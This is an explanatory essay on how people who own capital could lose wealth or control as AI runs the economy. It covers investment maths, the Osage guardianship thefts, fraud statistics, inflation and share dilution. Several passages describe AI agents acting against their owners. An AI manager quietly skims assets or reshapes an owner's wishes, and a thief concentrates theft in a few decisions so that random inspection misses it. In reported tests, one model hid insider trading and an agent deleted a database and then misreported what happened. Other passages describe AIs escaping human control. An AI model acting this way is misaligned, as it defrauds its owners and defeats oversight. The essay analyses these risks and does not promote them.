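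Bostrom's fitness-maximizers reinvest everything, so they could overtake eudaemonic agents in this way without taking any of the agents' property. Paying for necessities reduces a large owner's share proportionally much less than a small owner's. If necessities cost 30,000 in the first year and rise by 10 percent a year, while investments return 20 percent, a fund of 300,000 covers them for ever. A woman with 3 million can set aside 300,000 for necessities and reinvest the income from the other 2.7 million. If total wealth also grows by 20 percent a year, her share falls towards 90 percent of its original size and then levels off. A woman who starts with exactly 300,000 can also live on it for ever, but her share halves every eight years. The greater threat to a large owner's share is a style of living that becomes more expensive as she gets richer.

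### Which investors markets favour

Owners also differ in how well they invest. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* (2006), Blume and Easley asked which traders keep their wealth in the long run if people can bet on every possible event. Their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) explains the answer with a simple market. Each period, either A or B happens. Traders spend a fixed fraction of their wealth and divide the rest between tickets that pay if A happens and tickets that pay if B happens, in proportion to how likely they think each is. The price of a ticket is then the average of the traders' estimates, weighted by their wealth.

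Suppose two equally rich traders put the chance of A at 60 percent and 50 percent, and the ticket for A costs 0.55. If A happens, the first trader's share of their combined wealth rises from 50 percent to about 54.5 percent (50 × 60/55). If B happens, her share falls to about 44.4 percent. If A happens half the time, she falls behind her more accurate rival by about 2 percent a round on average.

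Blume and Easley combine accuracy and patience in a *survival index*,

*s* = ln *β* − Σ *q* ln(*q*/*b*),

where *β* is the weight a trader gives to the next period's enjoyment compared with this period's, *q* is the true probability of each event and *b* is the trader's estimate of it. The sum runs over all the events and is zero for a trader who knows the true odds. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually loses practically everything. The trader who believes in 60 percent pays a penalty of about 0.02, so with a *β* of 0.98 she does only as well as an accurate trader with a *β* of 0.96. Her error costs her as much as spending an extra 2 percent of her wealth every round.

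*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds that when traders reinvest their winnings, how fast they learn affects which of them survive. A human who picks stocks against AI traders should therefore expect to lose ground.

A passive investor can avoid this contest by buying every ticket in proportion to its market value, which earns her the average return whatever happens. She keeps her share however clever the others are, provided she doesn't spend a larger fraction of her wealth than they do.

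Many retirees would find it too risky to hold the whole market. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, nearly all wealth will almost certainly belong, in the far future, to people who invest roughly by the *Kelly rule*. This rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so investing either more or less than it recommends slows long-run growth. Suppose an investment either doubles or halves each year with even odds, and cash earns nothing. An investor who puts in everything is back where she started after one good year and one bad one. If she puts in half of her wealth each year, she gains 12.5 percent over the same two years, the most that any fixed fraction can achieve. If she puts in a tenth, she gains 4.5 percent. Investing only a tenth leaves her much less exposed to a run of bad years, but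 over the long run her wealth falls by half relative to the Kelly investor's about every 19 years.

### When patience does not win

Ramsey's result requires families that plan forever. He also considered people who ignore their heirs, start work without capital and spend all their savings before they die. Thrifty people then hold more capital in middle age, but no family accumulates all of it, because each generation starts again from its wages. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, reach a similar result for people who live forever but are continually joined by newcomers without capital. The most patient may own everything in the long run, but less patient people may instead own a lasting share. Both exceptions depend on newcomers saving from their wages, so they offer little to people who cannot earn.

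Heirs who waste their inheritance have also kept fortunes from growing forever. Trammell and Patel think that under full automation this would be the only remaining limit on old fortunes, and that a family that squandered its capital could never recover. They expect owners to rely more on trusts that pay descendants an income but stop them from spending the principal. Such a trust would also suit a retiree who doubts her own discipline. They also suggest a law requiring everyone to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, so that the fortunes of extreme savers cannot outgrow everyone else's.

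When growth is fast, a less patient household can also outgrow a more patient one if extra money loses value to it more slowly as it gets richer. A household's spending grows at a rate of (*r* − *ρ*)/*γ*, where *r* is the return on its wealth, *ρ* is its discount rate and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to it as it gets richer. With returns of 20 percent, a patient household with a *ρ* of 2 percent and a *γ* of 2 increases its spending by 9 percent a year. An impatient one with a *ρ* of 5 percent and a *γ* of 1 increases its spending by 15 percent a year and eventually owns nearly everything. Assadi's AI that wants only paperclips would presumably value the billionth paperclip as much as the first, so its *γ* would be zero. It would postpone all its spending for as long as the return stayed above its discount rate, and no human household's wealth could grow as fast.

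Markets can even favour people who are wrong. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, savers' money doubles every period, but one trader believes it will triple. This optimist therefore saves more than the realist, who cannot bet against him because no asset pays out only if the optimist is wrong. If they start with equal wealth, the realist owns less than 2 percent of their combined wealth after ten periods.

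A passive investor's share may take a very long time to shrink. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) finds that investors with mistaken beliefs eventually disappear if everyone has the same preferences, but that the process is "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate. A retiree with 30 years to live can mostly ignore this selection, but a digital mind that means to live for thousands of years cannot, especially if the economy and its traders run much faster than they do today.

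### Growth that an index fund misses

A passive investor keeps pace with total wealth only if she can buy every asset in proportion to its value. An index fund buys only publicly traded shares, and many firms do most of their growing before they go public.

Trammell and Patel observe that much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand rapidly, largely by taking customers from established ones. While such a firm is private, its gains go to founders, early employees and a few large investors. Ordinary savers get a little of this growth indirectly, because public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and because banks lend out deposits. But their funds also own the established firms that are losing customers.

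These firms stay private because outsiders find a promising algorithm harder to value than a factory, and publishing its details would help competitors. Small investors who cannot check such a firm offer less for its shares than a large investor who can. Extreme inequality would further weaken the case for listing, since a firm gains little from access to the public's savings if the public owns almost nothing. AI might reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value or by making it cheaper to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel also suggest that governments could let banks invest deposits more freely, or tax private firms more heavily than public ones.

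An index investor's share of total wealth can shrink slowly. Suppose private firms kept their current 19 percent of American corporate capital and returned 30 percent a year while public firms returned 20 percent. Total capital would then grow by 21.9 percent a year, and an index investor who spent nothing would see her share halve in about 44 years. If private firms held half of all capital, her share would halve in about 17 years.

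In the 2024 essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge forecast that humans might grow rich while their share of the economy shrank. Millidge thinks no investor can truly index an economy that is changing quickly, because most growth then happens in a few sectors, often new ones, and goes mainly to new firms. Some of these firms hardly need outside money, so outside investors can't buy their way in. An early industrialist could start with a small loan, buy one factory and use its profits to buy the next. Successful websites later needed so little investment that their founders kept much of the ownership.

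Robot factories and data centres cost far more than websites, and a firm that has to raise billions must share its gains with whoever supplies the money. The AI industry's heavy spending on chips and buildings is therefore somewhat reassuring for owners of capital in general. It is less reassuring for small savers, because the companies can raise the money from a few large investors.

### Does some wealth always leak away?

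Millidge argues more broadly that the original owners of an economy can keep their share only if they capture all of its new value. When a little always goes to newcomers, such as AI systems that trade on their own account, the newcomers invest it and grow along with everyone else, and the original owners lose a little more in each round. If the owners lose 1 percent of their share each time the economy doubles, they keep 0.99^120, or about 30 percent, of their original share after 120 doublings. If the 1 percent loss applies only to newly created wealth, their share falls half as much at each doubling and they keep about 55 percent.

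Owners can't capture all the value of their property because they don't know exactly what it is worth to the people who use it. Suppose a landlord rents out two identical plots. One tenant could pay up to 100 a year, and the other, who plans a new kind of factory, could pay up to 300. If the landlord knew this, he could charge each tenant the maximum and keep everything. Because he doesn't, he charges both 100, and the second tenant keeps 200 to invest. Millidge says that medieval landowners could take nearly all their tenants' surplus because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. Landowners didn't know what a factory would yield, though the person who meant to build it might have. AI systems with new kinds of business would have the same advantage over human investors, and competition among the investors would make it greater.

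A leak of 1 percent per doubling would hardly matter, though. An economy that doubles 120 times grows by a factor of about 10^36, but humanity's energy use can double only about 44 times before it equals the Sun's entire output. After 44 doublings, the original owners would still have 64 percent of their original share. But Millidge thinks that owners today capture less than half of new value. If they captured half, they would lose a quarter of their share at each doubling and have less than 6 percent of it left after ten.

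Millidge's claim that the original owners' share must shrink towards zero also depends on a steady net loss. If the leak halved with every doubling, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and so on, they would lose only about 2 percent of their share in total. Surprises might well become rarer as an economy matures and its owners learn what everything is worth. Trade can also return some of the wealth, if AI systems rent land or buy energy from humans. Millidge gives reasons to expect a steady net loss only while new sectors keep appearing.

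It also needs independent AI agents, as Millidge acknowledges. An AI that owns nothing cannot keep a surplus and invest it. If it invents a new kind of factory, the profit goes to the AI's owner. Millidge therefore wants to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He sees little commercial reason to build such agents, since companies would rather have AIs that do what their owners want. Mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy could still produce them, and he thinks their escape from human control is probably inevitable in the long run.

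A ban on AI property might therefore preserve the human share of wealth for a long time, but it would do little for a retiree with a small share. Her share falls by the same amount whether a new fortune belongs to an AI or a billionaire. If investors owned the AIs that founded new firms, the gains would go to large private investors, and founders without money would lose the advantage that L Rudolf L described. The ban could also fail in practice, because an AI that manages a company may be able to spend the company's profits on its own aims without owning anything.

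Letting AIs own property, as Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, propose, would deliberately let the human share of wealth shrink. Suppose all capital returns 20 percent a year before AI wages, and the AIs receive a tenth of that return as wages. Human owners then earn 18 percent. If nobody spends anything, the human share halves in about 41 years. Whether this is worth it for the humans depends on how much safer it makes the rest of their wealth.

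### When a smaller share matters

The woman in the opening example was 48 times richer by the time her share had halved, so she could buy 48 times as much of anything whose price had stayed the same. Millidge gives the example of descendants of the old aristocracy, who have lost most of their relative power but have modern medicine and easy travel. He thinks their lives are probably better than if the Industrial Revolution had never happened.

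The price of things in fixed supply can grow as fast as total wealth. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If buyers keep spending the same fraction of all wealth on beaches, the beach will cost 97 times as much by the time a passive investor has 48 times her original wealth, so she can afford about half as much of it as before. The same goes for an original painting or a house on the best street. People who want these things mainly because others cannot have them are competing for rank, and growth cannot make high rank more plentiful.

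Even an investor who does not care about beaches needs cropland for food. If owners of natural resources keep receiving about 5 percent of the world's income, land rents and prices rise roughly as fast as the economy. Suppose her wealth would now buy ten plots of cropland, each large enough to feed her, and her share of total wealth falls by 5 percent a year. After 46 years, her wealth would buy only one plot. Her falling share would then threaten her survival unless she had bought a plot or two at the beginning, even though her wealth had grown by 28 percent a year.

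When money decides political outcomes, influence depends on relative wealth. Suppose two sides lobby over a law, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If both spend the same fraction of their wealth, a group with 10% of all wealth has a 10% chance of winning, and a group with 1% has a 1% chance. A poorer group can improve its odds by spending a larger fraction, as people fighting for their pensions might. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, partly because welfare states have been growing for a long time. A person's vote counts the same even if their share of wealth shrinks, though the rich can try to sway voters.

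A group's ability to defend itself depends more on its relative wealth. If an attacker that owns nearly everything spends 1 percent of its wealth on weapons, that is about ten times the entire wealth of a group that owns a thousandth of the world. Some defences stay cheap however rich the attacker is. Encryption, for example, can be practically impossible to break, but it cannot guard a field or a power station. As a group's share shrinks, it also becomes less worth robbing, as long as the strong still fear that robbing it would weaken property law as a whole. But by then the group could not resist an attack on its own.

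## Legal ownership and actual control when AI agents manage assets

An investor who owns a slice of every public company earns the market's return without understanding any of the companies, but she relies on the people who run them to pay out the profits. If AI systems take over management, she will rely on managers whose work she may be unable to follow at all.

The classic account of this dependence is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means 1931), an article that led up to the book, distinguished ownership from effective control, which in a company mostly means the power to choose the board of directors. Means pointed out that if a child inherits a business, the child owns it but a guardian controls it.

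Shareholders in large companies also had legal ownership without much control. In 1929 the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of one percent of its stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 percent. A small shareholder could skip the yearly election or sign her vote over to a committee that the managers had picked, so the managers could in effect choose their own successors. Means estimated that managers controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, and 58 percent of those companies' combined wealth. Other companies had a controlling owner who had invested very little money. The Van Sweringen brothers used less than $20 million to control eight railways with assets of more than $2 billion, by stacking holding companies on top of one another.

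In *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, the law professor Brian Cheffins says he thinks Berle and Means were too early in declaring that ownership had separated from control. They had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88 companies they classed as under management control, and a government study in 1940 found a dominant owner in 139 of the 200 largest companies. The separation became normal after the Second World War. Pension funds and other institutions now own most shares and could, in theory, act together against a bad manager. Cheffins expects them to stay passive, especially the index funds, which compete by keeping their costs low.

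Shareholders have only weak control over managers, yet American shares have returned roughly 6 or 7 percent a year after inflation since the 1930s. Something has therefore made managers pass on most of what their companies earn.

### Checks that work for an owner who understands little

Shareholders can vote managers out, but voting well takes knowledge, money or both. John D. Rockefeller Jr. owned 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929 and still had to hire lawyers and write to thousands of shareholders to remove its chairman. He won 65 percent of the votes cast. An owner with a few hundred shares could not have mounted that campaign, and the small owners who voted in it mostly had to decide which side to trust.

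In an audit, the auditor has to understand the accounts, and the owner needs to know only whether the auditor is competent and independent. Managers also owe shareholders a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act in their interest. A court can enforce this duty, but only if somebody notices the breach and the judge can tell a dishonest deal from an unlucky one.

Takeovers protect shareholders who know nothing about how their company is run, provided that a rich outsider is well informed. Suppose managers run a company so wastefully that its shares sell for 75, when they would be worth 100 under good managers. An outsider who sees this can buy the shares for 85, replace the managers and gain 15 per share. Small shareholders who sell gain 10 per share, even if they have never read the accounts.

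A claim to a fixed payment is the easiest to check. A bondholder who expects 5,000 a year only needs to check that 5,000 arrived. A shareholder's dividend is harder to check because it depends on profits, which managers can understate or spend.

### Managers that are faster than their owners

Millidge, whose essay on capital ownership forecast a shrinking human share, also argues that owners have little practical power even over the companies they keep. Managers know a business from the inside and care about it above all others. An investor with shares in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them, and usually intervenes only to prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would have an even greater advantage over owners, because they could work faster, handle more information and coordinate more easily with other AI systems, often in industries that no human investor understands.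 He thinks people could permanently lose practical control long before they lost their majority of the wealth.

Owners might willingly give up actual control of their assets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies that insist on close human oversight will decide more slowly and lose ground to companies that don't. People able to check AI agents' work may also become scarce, since few will spend years learning work that they expect AI to take over. Investors who still want human auditors might then be unable to find qualified ones.

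Kulveit and colleagues also worry that companies, like states, could stop needing people. If companies could do without human workers and customers, AI systems could direct most economic activity towards ends that mean nothing to humans. An owner could still buy food with her dividends, whatever the company made. But if the managers reinvested all the profits forever, she could get money from her shares only by finding someone who wanted to buy them, however valuable they were.

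One concern is that AI work will be too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee. Size is the smallest of these problems. If one decision in 1,000 is dishonest, an inspector who examines 3,000 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one, whether there are a million decisions or a billion. Complexity is a larger problem. An inspector who recognises only one dishonest decision in a hundred would have to examine 300,000 for the same chance. A clever thief would also concentrate the theft in a few decisions. If it takes everything in ten decisions out of a billion, random inspection will almost certainly miss them, so the inspector has to know which decisions matter.

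### What a dishonest manager costs

Suppose a manager takes a fraction *f* of the owner's wealth every year, while the investments return *r*. If the owner spends nothing, a holding of *W* grows in *t* years to

*W*(1 + *r* − *f*)^*t*.

The theft lowers her return by exactly *f*. The table follows 100,000 for 30 years.

| | Investments return 5% | Investments return 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest manager | 432,000 | 23.7 million |
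| Manager takes 1% a year | 324,000 | 18.5 million |
| Manager takes 5% a year | 100,000 | 6.6 million |

A manager that takes 1 percent a year costs her about a quarter of what she would have had, and one that takes 5 percent costs her about three quarters. In the bottom right-hand case, her statements would still show a gain of 15 percent every year. If the manager invested what it took at 20 percent, it would own 17.1 million by the end, more than twice as much as she would. This transfer would be far faster than the leakage of new wealth to newcomers that worried Millidge.

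Someone who lives off her property is hurt sooner. The retiree's 300,000, invested at 20 percent, is just enough to cover necessities that start at 30,000 and rise by 10 percent a year. If her manager takes 1 percent a year, she runs out after 29 years. If it takes 5 percent, she runs out after 15. To keep covering her necessities, she would have needed about 333,000 in the first case and 600,000 in the second.

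An owner may not notice an AI agent stealing a small share of her assets each year, because normal swings in returns can hide the loss. As a rough rule, she needs (2*σ*/*f*)² years of records to detect the theft, where *σ* is the typical size of the yearly swings and *f* is the share stolen each year. If her returns swing by 20 percentage points, detecting a 1 percent theft takes about 1,600 years and detecting a 5 percent theft takes 64. She can detect theft much sooner by comparing her returns with those of owners of similar investments. If an honest manager would usually keep her within 2 points of the others, she would detect the 1 percent theft in about 16 years and the 5 percent theft within one.

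An owner can compare her returns with those of other owners without understanding the business, which makes the comparison valuable to human owners of AI-run companies. It fails if every manager takes the same cut, because the other owners lose just as much. That could happen without any conspiracy if most companies ran on copies of one AI system.

### Owners whose wishes the manager can change

In his February 2026 essay on economists' assumptions, Jan Kulveit thinks people may relate to far more capable AI systems as a five-year-old relates to her parents. The child has wishes of her own, but her parents can usually change them. They may use force or manipulation, but often they just point out consequences or show her something new. She also knows much less about the world than they do, so she would lose most bargains with them.

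A retiree might want to draw 30,000 a year from a fund whose AI manager earns a percentage of whatever stays invested. The manager could show her one worrying forecast after another until she asks for only 20,000. She would still own everything and would have approved every decision, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. Owners use votes and lawsuits to get what they want, so these are little use against a manager that has changed what they want.

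An AI manager could change some of an owner's wishes more easily than others. It might talk her out of buying a second house, but she would still get hungry and want dinner. Children also usually do well even though their parents have enormous power over them, because most parents love their children and the law restrains those who don't. How an owner fares under a much cleverer manager would similarly depend on what the manager cares about and who oversees it.

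Kulveit suggests that the law might protect adults' minds from some kinds of influence, as it already protects children's. He is not sure this would work, and it would mean giving up the assumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests. The United States once gave up that assumption for some of its richest people, with terrible results.

### The Osage guardianships

The United States had moved the Osage, a Native American people, from Kansas to what is now Oklahoma. Prospectors found oil there in the 1890s. When Congress divided up the reservation in 1906, Chief James Bigheart insisted that the tribe keep the mineral rights in common, according to the Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror*. Everyone on the tribal roll received a *headright*, a share of the oil income that they could pass on to their heirs. The website Famous Trials reports that a headright paid $221 in 1915 and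 $12,400 in 1923, the latter comparable to about $200,000 today.

In 1912 Congress gave Oklahoma's county courts authority over the money of Osage people it considered incompetent. A law of March 1921 freed adults with less than half Indian ancestry from restrictions. The others needed a certificate of competency to be freed. A restricted adult could receive no more than 1,000 dollars a quarter, about a third of what a headright earned in 1923. The courts appointed local white lawyers, businessmen and ranchers as guardians, who could refuse a purchase as small as a tube of toothpaste, according to Marketplace's *How government-mandated “guardianship” enabled the Osage murders* (2023). One guardian compared an Osage adult to "a child six or eight years old" who buys any new toy he sees.

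Some guardians were honest. Others kept their wards so short of money that the wards had to borrow from them, and then took property worth far more than the debt. Guardians who owned shops sold their wards goods at several times the normal price, and car dealers paid guardians for sending them customers.

An investigator for the Indian Rights Association, a campaigning group, followed the case of Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. Her income was at least 15,000 dollars a year. According to the investigator, her guardian told her that she had no money and gave her a dollar or two at a time as a "loan". When she moved away to live with her parents, he took her car and emptied her house, including the kitchen stove. When her baby fell ill, he refused to pay for a doctor, and the baby died. He had also charged her 2,750 dollars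 for eight months of petrol, which his father-in-law sold. The judge who approved that bill later left the bench and appeared in court as the guardian's lawyer.

Guardians had stolen at least 8 million dollars by 1924, according to an estimate that the journalist Vincent Schilling credits to the Indian Rights Association and other accounts credit to a government study. If about 1,000 restricted people each earned some 11,000 dollars a year from March 1921, the stolen money would be roughly a fifth of their income. The guardianship records are still sealed, so nobody outside the courthouse can check the total. According to a podcast transcribed by BNN Bloomberg, one ward, Myron Bangs Jr., paid for a private audit of his accounts and sent the results to the government. The Interior Department brought cases against about two dozen guardians, and all of them settled out of court.

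Some people profited more if an Osage headright owner died, because headrights passed to heirs. The rancher William Hale had relatives of Mollie Burkhart killed so that their headrights would pass to her, and through her to her husband Ernest, Hale's nephew. Ernest had applied to be Mollie's guardian in 1922. Local officials falsified death certificates and left most of the deaths uninvestigated until the federal Bureau of Investigation sent agents undercover. Hale went to prison for his part in killing Henry Roan, on whose life he held a $25,000 insurance policy. Thomas Richardson, in *Terror on the Osage Reservation*, puts the number of people killed at nearly 60, while the Osage Nation's estimates range from 25 into the hundreds.

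Congress tightened the rules in 1925, requiring guardians to submit yearly accounts to a federal agency and barring anyone who murdered an Osage from inheriting from the victim. The law also let the agency pay medical bills from its wards' savings, and over the next five years doctors billed about a thousand restricted people for $2.3 million. Some Osage had to bribe agency officials before they could spend their own money.

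The comparison with AI managers is imperfect because Congress forced guardians on the Osage, whereas an investor may choose her AI manager and dismiss it for as long as her contract holds. Many Osage also knew that their guardians were robbing them, but the courts would not listen because the judges and the guardians belonged to the same small circle. Better information would not have saved them, and it may not save the owner of an AI-run company if the AI systems that rob her also advise the court. The rule that individual Osage could not sell the minerals did give lasting protection, and the tribe still owns the minerals.

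### Owners who hand the money over

Scammers get their victims to consent, and older people with savings are valuable targets. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about 3 billion dollars to fraud in 2025, up from 600 million in 2020, according to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*, which summarises a Federal Trade Commission report. The commission estimated the full cost, including unreported cases, at between 13.3 and 119.5 billion. The FBI, which counts separately, received 201,266 complaints from this age group in 2025, with losses of 7.75 billion, or 38,500 dollars each on average, according to the housing news site HousingWire. People in their thirties and forties reported losing 4.6 billion, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*.

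Most of these thieves are strangers, so the figures provide little evidence about theft by relatives or guardians. According to The National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*, older adults reported losing money less often than younger ones but typically lost more when they did. They may lose more partly because they have more to take, so the figures don't show that old people are easier to fool.

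Between July 2025 and June 2026, the FBI contacted 10,143 people it believed to be victims of investment scams, and 77 percent of them had not realised they were being scammed. Many such scams show customers a growing balance on a fake trading site. A system that waits for the owner to complain would have missed that 77 percent, and these scams were run by humans.

### How much AI agents control today

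Computer programs already place most orders on American stock exchanges, but most of them follow rules that people wrote, and people can switch them off. Language models came later and mainly advise. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced the outside firms that had advised it on how to vote its American shares with an in-house AI system that analyses company meetings for its portfolio managers. A vote on a company's board may therefore already depend on an AI summary that no shareholder has read.

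Visa and Mastercard both announced systems in 2025 that let an AI agent pay with a customer's card, within limits the customer sets. An AI cannot open a bank account in its own name, because banks must identify a person or company behind each account. Cryptocurrency wallets do not require this, and software that holds a wallet's secret key can spend the contents without anyone's approval.

Early trials of AI agents revealed more incompetence than theft. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude sold goods below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The same year, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user ordered a freeze on changes, then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable.

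Other tests come closer to disloyalty. In a 2023 simulation, GPT-4 worked as a share trader for managers who disapproved of insider trading. Under pressure to make a profit, it often traded on a secret tip and hid the reason in its report. In a 2026 simulation, several models ran competing vending machine businesses. When a rival asked one of them for good suppliers, it passed on scammers' contact details to benefit its own business. Only GPT-4 deceived the people it worked for. Both tests used invented situations, and nobody has good figures on how often agents that handle real wealth act against its owners.

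### An agent on the owner's side

One remedy is to give each owner her own AI agent to watch the managers, vote her shares and warn her of trouble. The agent could read every transaction instead of a sample and work as fast as the managers. The owner would need to understand only what her agent told her.

Small owners would pay a larger share of their wealth for this. An agent that costs 1,000 a year takes 1 percent of a holding of 100,000 each year, the same share as the milder thief in the table, but only 0.01 percent of a holding of 10 million. A million small owners who shared one agent would each pay almost nothing, but they would have to agree on its instructions.

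A harder problem is checking the agent. The owner could hire several agents from different makers and compare their reports. If each misses one theft in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, two agents will both miss only one in a hundred. But if they learned from similar data, they might share a weakness that makes them all miss the same 5 percent of thefts. Even if their other mistakes are unrelated and each still misses one in ten of the remaining thefts, two agents will both miss about 6 percent, and ten agents will all miss about 5 percent. A thieving agent may well have the same weakness from its own training and know which thefts the others will miss.

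Her own agent could also change her wishes more easily than any manager could, since she would talk to it every day. If a broker supplied the agent for free, the broker might profit from every trade the agent recommended. She could protect herself by writing down her wishes in advance, as people do when they set up a trust. She might order the agent to pay her 30,000 a year, adjusted for the price of food, and never to sell the house. Any change could require a year's delay and the approval of a person she trusts. These instructions would protect her from a persuasive agent, but they would also bind her if the price of medicine rose tenfold.

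Kulveit and colleagues warn that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. A perfectly loyal agent might still advise its owner to invest in companies that had given up human oversight, because those companies earned more. If every owner took that advice, they would all receive the returns they were owed, but people could no longer steer the economy. This might be acceptable to a retiree who wants only food and housing, until businesses needed her land or those in power stopped enforcing her claims. A rich owner's loyal agent would also have good reason to outwit her cheaper one.

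An owner who trusts no agent can hold assets she can check herself, such as the house she lives in or a government bond with a fixed payment. She would probably earn much less than investors in AI-run companies. The bond would also expose her to inflation.

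## Losses through taxes, inflation and diluted shares

A retiree can check that every payment on her government bond arrives on time, but the payments may still leave her unable to buy food, even though nobody has robbed her or removed her as the registered owner. Who can cause such a loss, and how, depends on what she owns.

Bonds, annuities and many company pensions entitle their owners to a fixed sum of money. A share entitles its owner to a fraction of whatever a firm has left after paying everyone else. Owning a house or a field doesn't entitle anyone to a payment, but the owner can use it or rent it out.

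| What she owns | Who can shrink it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sums of money | The government and its central bank | They let prices rise and hold interest below inflation |
| Shares in firms | Managers and controlling shareholders | They sell new shares cheaply to themselves |
| Land, houses and other things | Whoever sets the taxes | They tax the thing itself, even if it earns nothing |

### Inflation and fixed payments

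Suppose a woman has a pension of 30,000 a year, fixed for life, and prices rise by 10 percent a year. After five years, her pension buys what 18,600 bought at the start. After ten years it buys what 11,600 did, and after 20 years what 4,460 did. By then she would need about 202,000 a year to live as well as she did in the first year.

Lenders who expect inflation demand more interest. If they want to gain 3 percent a year after inflation and expect prices to rise by 10 percent, they will ask for about 13 percent. Lenders therefore lose when inflation is higher than they expected, or when something stops interest rates from rising to match it.

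Income tax adds to the loss, because most countries tax the whole interest payment, including the part that only makes up for inflation. If a bond pays 12 percent while prices rise by 10, its owner gains about 1.8 percent in purchasing power. If the state takes a quarter of her interest, she loses about 0.9 percent.

### Holding interest below inflation

*Financial repression* means policies that keep interest rates below free-market levels and stop savers from moving their money elsewhere. *The Liquidation of Government Debt* (Reinhart and Sbrancia, 2014) studies how twelve countries used it between 1945 and 1980, when many of them had large war debts. Governments capped the interest that banks could pay, made banks and pension funds hold government bonds, and restricted investment abroad. The United States banned private holdings of gold coins and bullion from 1933 until the end of 1974.

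In 1951 the US Treasury offered investors a bond that paid slightly more interest than their old ones but that they could not sell for 29 and a half years. William McChesney Martin, a Treasury official, told the Federal Reserve that some people would think it a "trick issue", and added, "It is." By 1980 American prices had more than tripled, so the principal repaid to an investor who held the bond to the end could buy less than a third of what it could have bought in 1951.

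If savers expect inflation of 4 percent and would freely lend at 6 percent, they expect to gain 1.9 percent after inflation. If the government caps interest at 2.5 percent and inflation turns out to be 6 percent, they lose 3.3 percent instead. The cap accounts for about 3.4 points of the roughly 5-point difference, and the unexpected inflation accounts for the rest. If the government's debt equals a year's national income, the real value of that debt falls by 3.3 percent of that income in one year, without budget cuts or votes on new taxes.

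Real interest rates in the advanced economies were negative in about half of the years from 1945 to 1980. Reinhart and Sbrancia estimate that financial repression, which held interest rates below the market level, saved twelve governments between 1 and 5 percent of national income a year on average. These estimates depend on what real rate is assumed for a free market, since nobody knows what it would have been. For the United States, the yearly saving is 1 percent of national income if the free-market rate was 1 percent, and 2.1 percent if it was 3 percent. Reinhart and Sbrancia attribute more of the savers' losses to repression than to surprise inflation, except towards the end of the period.

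Losses to savers explain only part of the fall in American public debt from 106 percent of national income in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, simulated what would have happened if there had been no surprise inflation, if the Federal Reserve had not held down interest rates until 1951, and if taxes had exactly covered spending other than interest. Debt would have fallen only to 74 percent. Economic growth therefore explains 32 points of the 83-point fall, and savers and taxpayers together account for the other 51.

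The economist George Hall explains in the Mercatus Center's *George Hall on Financing World War II and Managing Post-War Debt* that wartime price controls had made government bonds look safe. After the government lifted the controls, savers lost about a fifth of the bonds' real value in two years of 10 percent inflation.

Americans with cash could still buy shares, which returned well above inflation over the long run. Financial repression mostly hurt people who wanted safe investments, as retirees usually do.

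A saver can also limit her losses by lending for short periods. If she holds one-year bonds, unexpected inflation can reduce her return for only a year before she lends again at a new rate. This is one reason *Inflating away the public debt?* (Hilscher, Raviv and Reis, 2022) concludes that inflation alone is unlikely to reduce the burden of American public debt by much. But the paper also finds that bondholders could lose a lot if the government combined inflation with rules that forced them to wait longer for their money, as the 1951 bond did.

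Full automation might tempt governments more toward financial repression if it raised interest rates as much as Trammell and Patel expect. A government that owed a year's national income at 20 percent interest would spend a fifth of that income on interest each year. Fast growth would also raise its tax revenue, but only if it could tax the owners of the machines. If it could not, capping the interest on its debt would be easier than trying to tax profits they held abroad.

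### New shares at a low price

A firm can issue new shares without making its existing shareholders poorer. Suppose a firm is worth 1 million and has 10,000 shares, so each is worth 100. A retiree owns 100 of them, worth 10,000. If the firm sells another 10,000 shares at 100 each, it gains 1 million in cash and is now worth 2 million. Her stake falls from 1 percent to half a percent, but it is still worth 10,000.

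Now suppose the firm sells the 10,000 new shares to its managers for 10 each. The firm is then worth 1.1 million, and each of its 20,000 shares is worth 55. The retiree's holding has fallen from 10,000 to 5,500. The managers paid 100,000 for shares worth 550,000, and their gain of 450,000 equals the old shareholders' loss.

Smaller share issues are harder to notice. If managers award themselves new shares equal to 5 percent of the total every year and do nothing in return, each old share will be worth 4.8 percent less after one year than it would have been otherwise, and 62 percent less after 20 years. If the firm is growing, shareholders could miss the loss, just as they can miss a manager's theft.

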